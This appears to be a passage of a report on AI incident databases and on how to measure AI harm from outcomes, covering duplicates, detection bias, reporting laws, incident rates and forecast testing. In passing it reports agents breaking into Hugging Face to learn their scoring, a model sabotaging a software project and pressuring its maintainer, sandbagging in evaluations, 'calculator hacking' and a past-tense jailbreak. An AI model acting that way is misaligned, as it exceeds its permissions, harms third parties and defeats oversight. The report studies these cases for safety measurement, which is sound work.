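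In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database's (AIID) numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July. The two differ just as much in how quickly they add entries. Stanford HAI reports 362 AIID incidents for all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while AIM recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

AIM's total greatly overstates the number of separate incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIM and AIID with a third database, removed hazards and grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 appeared only in AIM. AIM had about 17,000 records at the time. Even if it also contained every incident in the other two databases, that suggests only about half of its records were distinct incidents.

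### What else the counts measure

Many of AIM's hazards are warnings. In September 2026, the OECD's list included a security forum in Beijing where experts called for talks between the United States and China on AI safety, which AIM filed as a hazard in China. In November, Norway restricted new data centres to protect its electricity supply, and AIM recorded this as a hazard in Norway. It recorded another in Bulgaria because the country's ombudsman objected to automated reviews of disability decisions. The readiness indices reward this kind of attention to risk, but a simple count by country would treat it as a bad sign. Researchers can avoid this by counting only incidents.

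Duplicates are harder to remove. AIM adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can therefore produce several records. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

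AIID has fewer duplicates, but one of its records can cover a single victim or thousands. The same search found 12 AIID records for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, such as an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm across those 12 records, nearly all of them from two of the broader accounts.

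The databases also miss almost everything that doesn't make the news. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from company figures and surveys that chatbots mishandled about 4 million conversations with Americans about suicide or self-harm in 2025. That was about two thirds more than in 2024, but the number of such conversations had tripled, so the chatbots had become less likely to respond badly. A rise in the number of incidents could therefore mean that a product has become more dangerous or just that people are using it more.

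Press attention also changes. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth in AIM may reflect more articles about AI. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer, according to a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). Some harms never make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event.

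Language matters most in AIID, which depends mainly on English-language media. Its editors are trying to correct this, and their efforts affect the counts. Between May and July 2026, AIID added 148 incidents, and at least 15 of their titles concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. This cluster reflects where the editors searched, not a sudden rise in AI harm there. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos led to a closer look at Kosovo's local press and then to a search through older stories. If the editor had picked Albania or North Macedonia instead, the cluster might well have appeared there.

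Even a correct incident record can be assigned to the wrong country. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Iranian, Russian and Yemeni groups had used its model Claude for military and espionage operations. AIM filed the incident under the United States, where Anthropic is based. This makes sense for measuring the harm that American companies' products make possible, but not for measuring harm to people in the United States.

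### Why better detection looks like more harm

Suppose country A has an active press, a safety institute and a hotline for complaints, while country B has none of these:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share found | 60% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | **60** | **20** |

Country B has twice as many incidents as Country A but records only a third as many. Since A records six times as large a share of its incidents, B will look safer unless it has more than six times as many incidents as A.

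Now suppose B sets up an agency that prevents a quarter of its incidents and finds 60% of the rest. Real incidents fall from 200 to 150, but recorded incidents rise from 20 to 90. A newspaper relying on the database would report that AI harm had more than quadrupled since the agency opened.

The same bias affected reported COVID-19 deaths, and it may partly explain why poorer countries have lower incident exposure in the AGILE Index by Zeng and colleagues.

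Companies face the same distortion and have more control over it, because they often learn of misuse before anyone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by such agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in it, and it seldom mentions safeguards that work.

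Anthropic's announcement in September, for example, seems to have produced two records in AIM. The first, listed on 10 September, was a report that Anthropic had blocked attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, missile guidance and cyberattacks. The second, listed a day later, covered the military and espionage operations. A company that never looked for such users, or found them and kept quiet, would have had neither record.

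Companies rarely disclose incidents. Those listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues searched such companies' filings for 1,901 incidents that involved them and found that the companies had reported 33, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the companies had never mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for two thirds of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The unreported incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, so this isn't evidence of lawbreaking. But a database built on voluntary admissions would be nearly empty.

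Incident counts also depend on a company's size. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner. Among unlisted companies, OpenAI is followed by TikTok and then Anthropic. These companies have enormous numbers of users and get constant press coverage, so their ranking is weak evidence of how careful they are.

### Two incidents in July 2026

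In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

That same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model tried to sabotage a real software project and put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says that no harm resulted.

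Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in the Future of Life Institute's summer ranking. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so neither incident could have affected the grades. A high rank doesn't mean that a company's models will stay under control, and even the best company's overall mark was mediocre. A reader who took "first for safety" to mean "least likely to cause an incident" would have been wrong within weeks.

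The incidents also don't show that the ranking is upside down and that Mistral, which came last, is the safest of the nine. Breaking into another company's systems takes skill, and a weaker model might have stayed within its test only because it couldn't get out. OpenAI was also running about 1,200 agents, which gave it many more chances of an incident than a company that tests a handful. The public knows a good deal about both incidents because outsiders investigated them and published their findings. A similar incident at a company that admits no outside testers might have left no record. To judge the companies' safety practices, a researcher would have to know what would have happened if another company had run the same models in the same tests, and nobody knows that.

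The British test also shows how capacity can create an incident. Several national indices give a country points for having a safety institute, but here the institute's own test led to the attack. It is also unclear which country's total should include the incident, since the tester was British, the developer was American and the maintainer could have been anywhere.

The databases recorded incidents late. One AIM record of the Hugging Face break-in is dated 4 September and combines the break-in with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. AIID's summary for May to July left out several notable late-July incidents involving AI agents because its editors processed them after the cutoff.

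### What developers must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the record less dependent on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties as narrow and fragmented. These are the main ones, with the deadlines in the laws as originally adopted:

| Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
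| EU: providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| California: developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
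| New York: developers of frontier models, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | The state | 72 hours | No duty to publish |

The EU's rules cover the most companies, but the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

The two American laws cover only a few developers and mostly extreme events. California's law, as passed, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have been reportable under that heading, although regulators would want to hear about that kind of warning.

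In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Australia may soon require them. In November, according to AIM, its prime minister announced an AI regulator that will demand rapid reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

The OECD's common reporting framework provides standard fields, such as country, industry and people affected, so that reports from different places can be compared. It doesn't require anyone to report, and it sets no deadline. AIM already fills in some of these fields from news stories. The OECD is developing a process for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

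### What better reporting would correct

A legal duty to report clearly defined incidents would reduce the influence of language and news value on the counts, since a company would have to report a serious failure in Slovenia as well as one in San Francisco. Giving each case a single official ID number would prevent most duplicates. A count of zero would also mean more than it does today, when Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records is no evidence that a country has no incidents.

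Reporting can itself improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. That benefit came from publication, which European and American AI laws largely don't require. Confidential reports may help a regulator, but outside researchers can't use them to test a scorecard.

Better detection won't give a correct ranking unless it improves enough in every country. Suppose country A has 100 incidents and country B has 200, and a new law raises the share found to 90% in A and from 10% to 40% in B. A would then record 90 incidents and B would record 80, so B would still look slightly safer despite having twice as many. B would have to find more than 45% of its incidents to rank as less safe than A. The law would also quadruple B's recorded count without any increase in harm, so a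 researcher would have to treat the years before and after it as separate series.

A company can also report only what it knows about. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and run usually can't see what people do with it, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can search for misuse. Under the same law, the second company would therefore file more reports even if both models did equal damage. Criminals who use AI for fraud won't report themselves. Mengesha and colleagues found the evidence on deepfake scams and cyberattacks too weak to say whether these harms were rising or falling relative to exposure.

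Aviation has had mandatory investigations for decades, but its records still have gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a paper for the UN's aviation agency on 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. Investigators had published a final report on only 57% of them, partly because some countries lack the capacity to do so. Minor events are even harder to track. Pilots interviewed in Greece said fear of blame and damage to their careers kept people from reporting.

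Using incident counts in a safety grade is risky because if every report lowers a company's score, its managers have a reason to define incidents narrowly and look for them less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studies nine safety-critical industries, examines how voluntary channels and reports of near misses can supplement mandatory reports of serious harm. Voluntary reports are useful for learning how accidents happen, but their number depends heavily on how safe a company's staff feel speaking up.

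## What would an independent, outcome-based risk measure look like?

Some of the best outcome data on any AI product come from self-driving cars. American regulators require the companies that run them to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, combined the two in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile from 2021 to 2024 than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

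Nobody can yet produce such a figure for chatbots or AI agents, but the study shows what it would take.

### Rules for building the measure

Researchers have to define harm before they calculate scores. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied reports that companies had sent to the regulator, some of which described cars running over small debris or parking gates coming down on a car. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the results could therefore change the crash count by a factor of more than four.

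For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues offer a template question with four blanks: among [subjects] with [opportunity for harm], how many [events] happen in [period]? In their example, the subjects are conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the measure is how many of these each year include a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. Filling in the blanks defines the harm and the exposure before counting begins.

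Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why to work in this order in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Evaluators tend to start from the data they have, although regulators may have collected those data for another purpose. California's "disengagement" reports, for example, record activity during the testing of self-driving cars. A company that tests on difficult streets can have more disengagements than one that tests on easy streets, even if its cars are better, so the reports don't reliably rank companies, although they look like a ranking.

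Hazard, exposure, safeguards and outcomes should each have their own figure, because the same number of incidents can come from a dangerous model with few users or a fairly safe one with many. A safeguard figure alone doesn't show how much exposure varies between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of a benchmark with refusal rates above 80% for every kind of harmful request. After allowing for how often real users raise each subject, the paper estimates an exposure of about 7 per 100,000 queries for hateful or toxic content and about 1,150 for violence and extremism. Separate figures also show why a risk is low. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a single score would hide that reason.

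No input should enter both sides of a comparison. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident, even with outcome data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes an index of AI incidents that averages press reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The disclosures include the number of accounts that Anthropic banned, which partly depends on how hard its staff looked for them. If a researcher compared this index with a capacity score that counts safety staff, more staff would raise both numbers, and capacity would look harmful.

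Someone other than the rated company should collect the outcome data. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the audit market for some plants to give auditors a reason to be accurate. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

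Complete independence is rarely possible, because the company usually has the only full record of how people use its product. Lin and colleagues argue that shutting the company out would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible, so they recommend openness about methods, independent replication and controlled access to data. The company can supply the usage data while outsiders define the harm, count it and check the company's figures against its logs.

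The usage data need checking too. Waymo (2026) calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, based on more than 220 million miles. The independent study, which covers about 50 million miles, puts the reduction at 81%. This agreement is reassuring about how Waymo handles crash reports, but both calculations use Waymo's own mileage figures. If Waymo overstated its mileage, both results would be too favourable.

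The measure's data and weights should be public so that others can find problems with it. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while a matching index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore appear to have fallen by more than 80%. The report recalculates this ratio after leaving out one or two data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose when press reports and lawsuits were both left out, leaving only the companies' own disclosures. The report attributes this partly to missing data for 2023, and acknowledges that the incident index is a weak measure of what it is supposed to capture. Readers can judge both points because the report lists every series.

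### Rates and totals

Here are three invented developers of AI assistants. The capacity score covers their staff, policies and testing programmes, and outsiders have confirmed the incidents.

| Developer | Capacity score | Confirmed incidents | Hours of use (millions) | Incidents per 100 million hours | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 1,000 | 4 | 2.9 to 5.4 |
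| B | 50 | 8 | 100 | 8 | 3.5 to 16 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.4 to 72 |

Developer A has the most capacity, the lowest incident rate and the highest incident total. C's product has five times as many incidents per hour as A's, but A's has caused 20 times as many incidents overall. A could truthfully cite the rate in its own favor, and a critic could just as truthfully cite the total against it.

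The rate is the better guide for someone choosing an assistant, because it estimates the risk of an hour's use. A regulator who has time to inspect only one company should also look at the total. Preventing a tenth of A's incidents would mean four fewer, which is a larger reduction than closing C down would achieve. The rate matters to the regulator again if C is growing, because C would have 200 incidents if it reached A's size and its incident rate stayed the same.

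That forecast is very uncertain because C's rate comes from two incidents. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with those incidents, is 2.4 to 72 per 100 million hours, so C's true rate could be lower than A's. At a rate of 2.4, C would have two or more incidents in 10 million hours only 2.5% of the time, and at 72 it would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At A's rate, C would average 0.4 incidents in 10 million hours and would have two or more about 6% of the time.

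The rates could also differ because people use the three products for different things. Suppose every assistant has 2 incidents per 100 million hours of office work and 20 per 100 million hours of medical advice. If medical advice makes up 11% of A's use, a third of B's and all of C's, the expected rates are 4, 8 and 20. The products would be equally safe, and the capacity score would measure only which markets the companies serve. Researchers should therefore compare rates within each kind of use, as epidemiologists compare death rates within age groups.

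An hour is also a doubtful unit for agents, since a company can run a thousand agents at once. Agent-hours, completed tasks or actions with access to outside systems may be better denominators, but incident catalogues rarely have data on any of these. *The Agent Incident Registry* rules out using its own records to rank vendors or score deployment risk, because public disclosures don't include exposure.

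Incident counts and incident rates can show different trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which depends on press coverage, with the collisions that companies must report to California. From 2019 to early 2025, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. Over the period with mileage data, the number of press-based incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline could be due to chance.

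In the self-harm conversations that Mengesha and colleagues studied, the share that chatbots handled badly fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but the number handled badly rose. The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure is falling. After allowing for the uncertainty in their estimates, they give that label a weight of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

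### Candidate measures and their weaknesses

Confirmed harm per unit of use is the most direct measure, and the Waymo study is its best current example. The measure's main weakness is that someone has to disclose how much the system is used. Cruise, Zoox and other companies had 70 of the crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but IIHS could not calculate their rates because they do not publish their mileage. Small numbers are a problem even for Waymo. Its crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively little. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

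Failure rates in standard outside tests don't depend on anyone reporting an incident. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an unsafe model fails on a share p₁ of prompts and an acceptable one on a smaller share p₀. After n prompts without a failure,

odds that the model is unsafe = earlier odds × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

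If the shares are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds by a factor of ten, so AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. If the shares are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run through all 520 prompts cuts the odds by only 23%. A test that gives good evidence about common failures can therefore give almost none about rare ones.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models deliberately underperformed during evaluations, and others in which rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got around safety training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked how well OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts predict behaviour in ChatGPT. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at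 least 1.5 from one model to the next, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A company can learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. One example is the British test in July 2026, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project without causing harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to aviation, where people who report safety problems get limited immunity from enforcement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymous American database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. But the number of reports depends on people's willingness to speak up, so near misses are a poor way to rank companies unless outsiders look for them in the same way at every company. Reporting also doesn't guarantee a repair. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only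 a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response.

A rater could also count how often a company breaks its own commitments. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what a violation is. Phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to establish that a company has broken a promise. A bare count would also favour companies that promise little, because a company that keeps 18 of 20 firm commitments would score worse than one that makes none. The rater should therefore publish the commitments next to the breaches, and use the text in force on a fixed date so that a company can't delete a promise shortly before breaking it. Even then, the count would measure only how reliably a company keeps its commitments, which may not protect anyone.

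Random audits reduce a company's control over what outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a single organisation or small team does the assessment, and some very recent assessments of frontier AI are at this level. The highest includes access to training data and model weights, continuous monitoring and regular unannounced inspections. An auditor with that much access could draw a random sample of a company's logs and count the serious failures, including those no user had complained about. If 50 of 10,000 sampled sessions contained one, the estimated rate would be 0.5%. But the company has to grant access, users' privacy limits what auditors can read, and the logs may not show what happened after a conversation ended.

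Insurance and legal claims come from people who say they have lost something. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counts 173 lawsuits over generative or frontier AI from 2023 to 2025, and the yearly number roughly tripled. The count focuses on the United States, records suits filed rather than won, and includes copyright disputes, which don't measure safety. Most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers are now adding exclusions, so some harms will disappear from their claims without becoming rarer. Claims can also arrive after the developer has replaced the model that caused the loss. The same report estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, too fast for the usual models based on past claims.

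For common harms, a random audit of logs looks like the strongest of these measures, because one sample shows both how many failures occurred and how much the system was used, and press attention doesn't affect it. Claims and independently confirmed incidents could capture damage that the logs miss. Averaging all six measures into one grade would bring back the old problem, since a company could offset confirmed injuries by keeping its promises.

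### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of the three developers has caused a catastrophe, but this doesn't mean that their risk is zero. If the chance of a catastrophe in any hour of use is p, the chance of getting through n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

upper 95% limit for p = 3 / n

Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that nobody saw in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The limit is 0.3 catastrophes per 100 million hours for developer A and 30 for C, a hundred times as high only because C's product has had a hundredth of the use. The limit is therefore a poor score, since it would rank the smallest company as the most dangerous. The same problem occurs in drug safety,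 where the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

The limit on the total is less reassuring for a large company. If A's billion hours took a year, a rate of 0.3 per 100 million hours would mean three catastrophes a year. One clean year can't rule out an average of nearly three catastrophes a year for any developer, because 3/n multiplied by n is always 3. Ten clean years at the same level of use can't rule out an average of 0.3 a year.

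A count of zero events also means little if nobody looked thoroughly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a model secretly sabotaged its developer's research, the record might show no incidents.

The rule fails when models change quickly, because experience with an old model may not apply to a new one. If A replaces its model every two months, the current model has at most a sixth of the year's use, and its limit rises from 0.3 to 1.8 per 100 million hours. Adding the older models' hours would lower the limit again, but that assumes the new model is no more dangerous than they were.

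More testing has limited value when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Skilled attackers can learn more from each attempt. Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure at a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, a failed campaign is no evidence that the model is safe, however high the team's usual success rate.

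Precursor events give researchers something to count. A precursor is an event that could have led to a catastrophe if more had gone wrong, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. The calculation has two parts:

expected catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

If there are 12 escapes a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected rate is 0.012 catastrophes a year, or about one every 83 years. Twelve escapes give a much firmer estimate of the escape rate than zero catastrophes give of the catastrophe rate. But the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe is usually a judgement, and if the true chance is one in 100, the risk is ten times as high. That chance can also rise quickly with capability. An escaped agent that can only copy a few files this year might be able to disable a network next year,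 so the risk could grow even if the number of escapes stays constant.

Expert forecasts can fill in such missing numbers if someone checks the experts' accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, with most work on general patterns and causes rather than on how often incidents will occur. Mengesha and colleagues turn to experts only when public data can't support even a rough estimate. Their method gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if the experts can't agree.

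A publisher can check forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score works well for common events but poorly for rare ones. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% will average 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% will average 0.00998. Telling them apart would take a very large number of questions, even though the second forecaster understates the risk by a factor of ten.

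The practical approach is to test forecasters on precursors to a catastrophe, such as how many agents will escape from test environments next quarter, and then give more weight to accurate forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Their skill may not carry over to events that nobody has seen. Rapid change in AI makes this worse, because a developer may withdraw a model before a question about it is resolved, and a good record on last year's systems may be a poor guide to the next ones.

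### A plan for testing a capacity score

To test whether a capacity score predicts harm, its publisher should first settle, on a single date, each company's score, the definition of harm, the source of the outcome data and the statistical test. Outsiders who don't know the scores should then count the harms over the following year. This stops anyone from adjusting the score after an incident, or from deciding that an incident doesn't count because a highly rated company caused it.

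The score then has to beat a baseline that knows only how much people use each product and how capable the model is. A common choice for counts is

log(expected incidents) = log(hours of use) + a + b × capability

Researchers estimate a and b from earlier data and predict the next year's incidents. They repeat this with an extra term, c × capacity score. If the extra term doesn't improve the predictions, the capacity score adds nothing useful to what people already know.

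The three invented developers had 50 incidents in 1,110 million hours of use. If all three had the same incident rate, A would have 45 incidents, B 4.5 and C 0.45. The actual counts were 40, 8 and 2, so a baseline using only hours of use predicts the order of the totals. The capacity score should therefore be tested against the differences from that baseline. A had 11% fewer incidents than expected, B had 1.8 times as many and C had 4.4 times as many. Ranking the developers by capacity gives the same order as ranking them by these differences, but with three developers this would happen by chance one time in six. A real test needs many more products and several years of data, and it has to account for products from the same company not being independent.

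Finally, researchers should repeat the test without shared inputs. They should remove indicators such as incident response from the capacity score and exclude outcomes known only through the company's own disclosures. If the score no longer predicts harm, the overlap may explain why it did before. If it still predicts harm, it is useful as a forecast, although a common cause such as the company's wealth or choice of market could explain both the score and the harm.

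Williams and colleagues have carried out much of this plan at OpenAI, for models instead of companies. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed information that could identify users, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate of each. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

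Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared their predictions with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not better overall. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were closer in 8 of 11 cases. The largest miss was "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that the researchers predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2.

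The correlation of 0.91 is much less impressive when compared with the baseline. Outsiders could repeat some of this work with public collections of chats, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but still informative predictions. They would still need OpenAI's help to learn the real rates after release.

Other recent work covers different parts of the plan:

| Work | Outcome | Exposure | Who counts the outcomes | Tests a forecast? |
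|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes that people would report to the police | Miles driven | Outside researchers, from company reports | No |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbots' bad handling of self-harm | Conversations about self-harm | Outside researchers, partly from company figures | No |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Press reports, lawsuits and company disclosures | Users, messages, computing and spending | Outside analysts, partly from company figures | No |
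| Williams and colleagues | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Conversations | The developer | Yes |

None of them tests whether a company's safety grade predicts its later record. Researchers could run a first trial with the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades, which are already public and rest on evidence from before the July incidents. Those incidents are now well known, so the count of harms should start only after researchers have published their definition of harm. Nine companies are too few for a firm answer, but a trial would show which of them will disclose how much people use their products.
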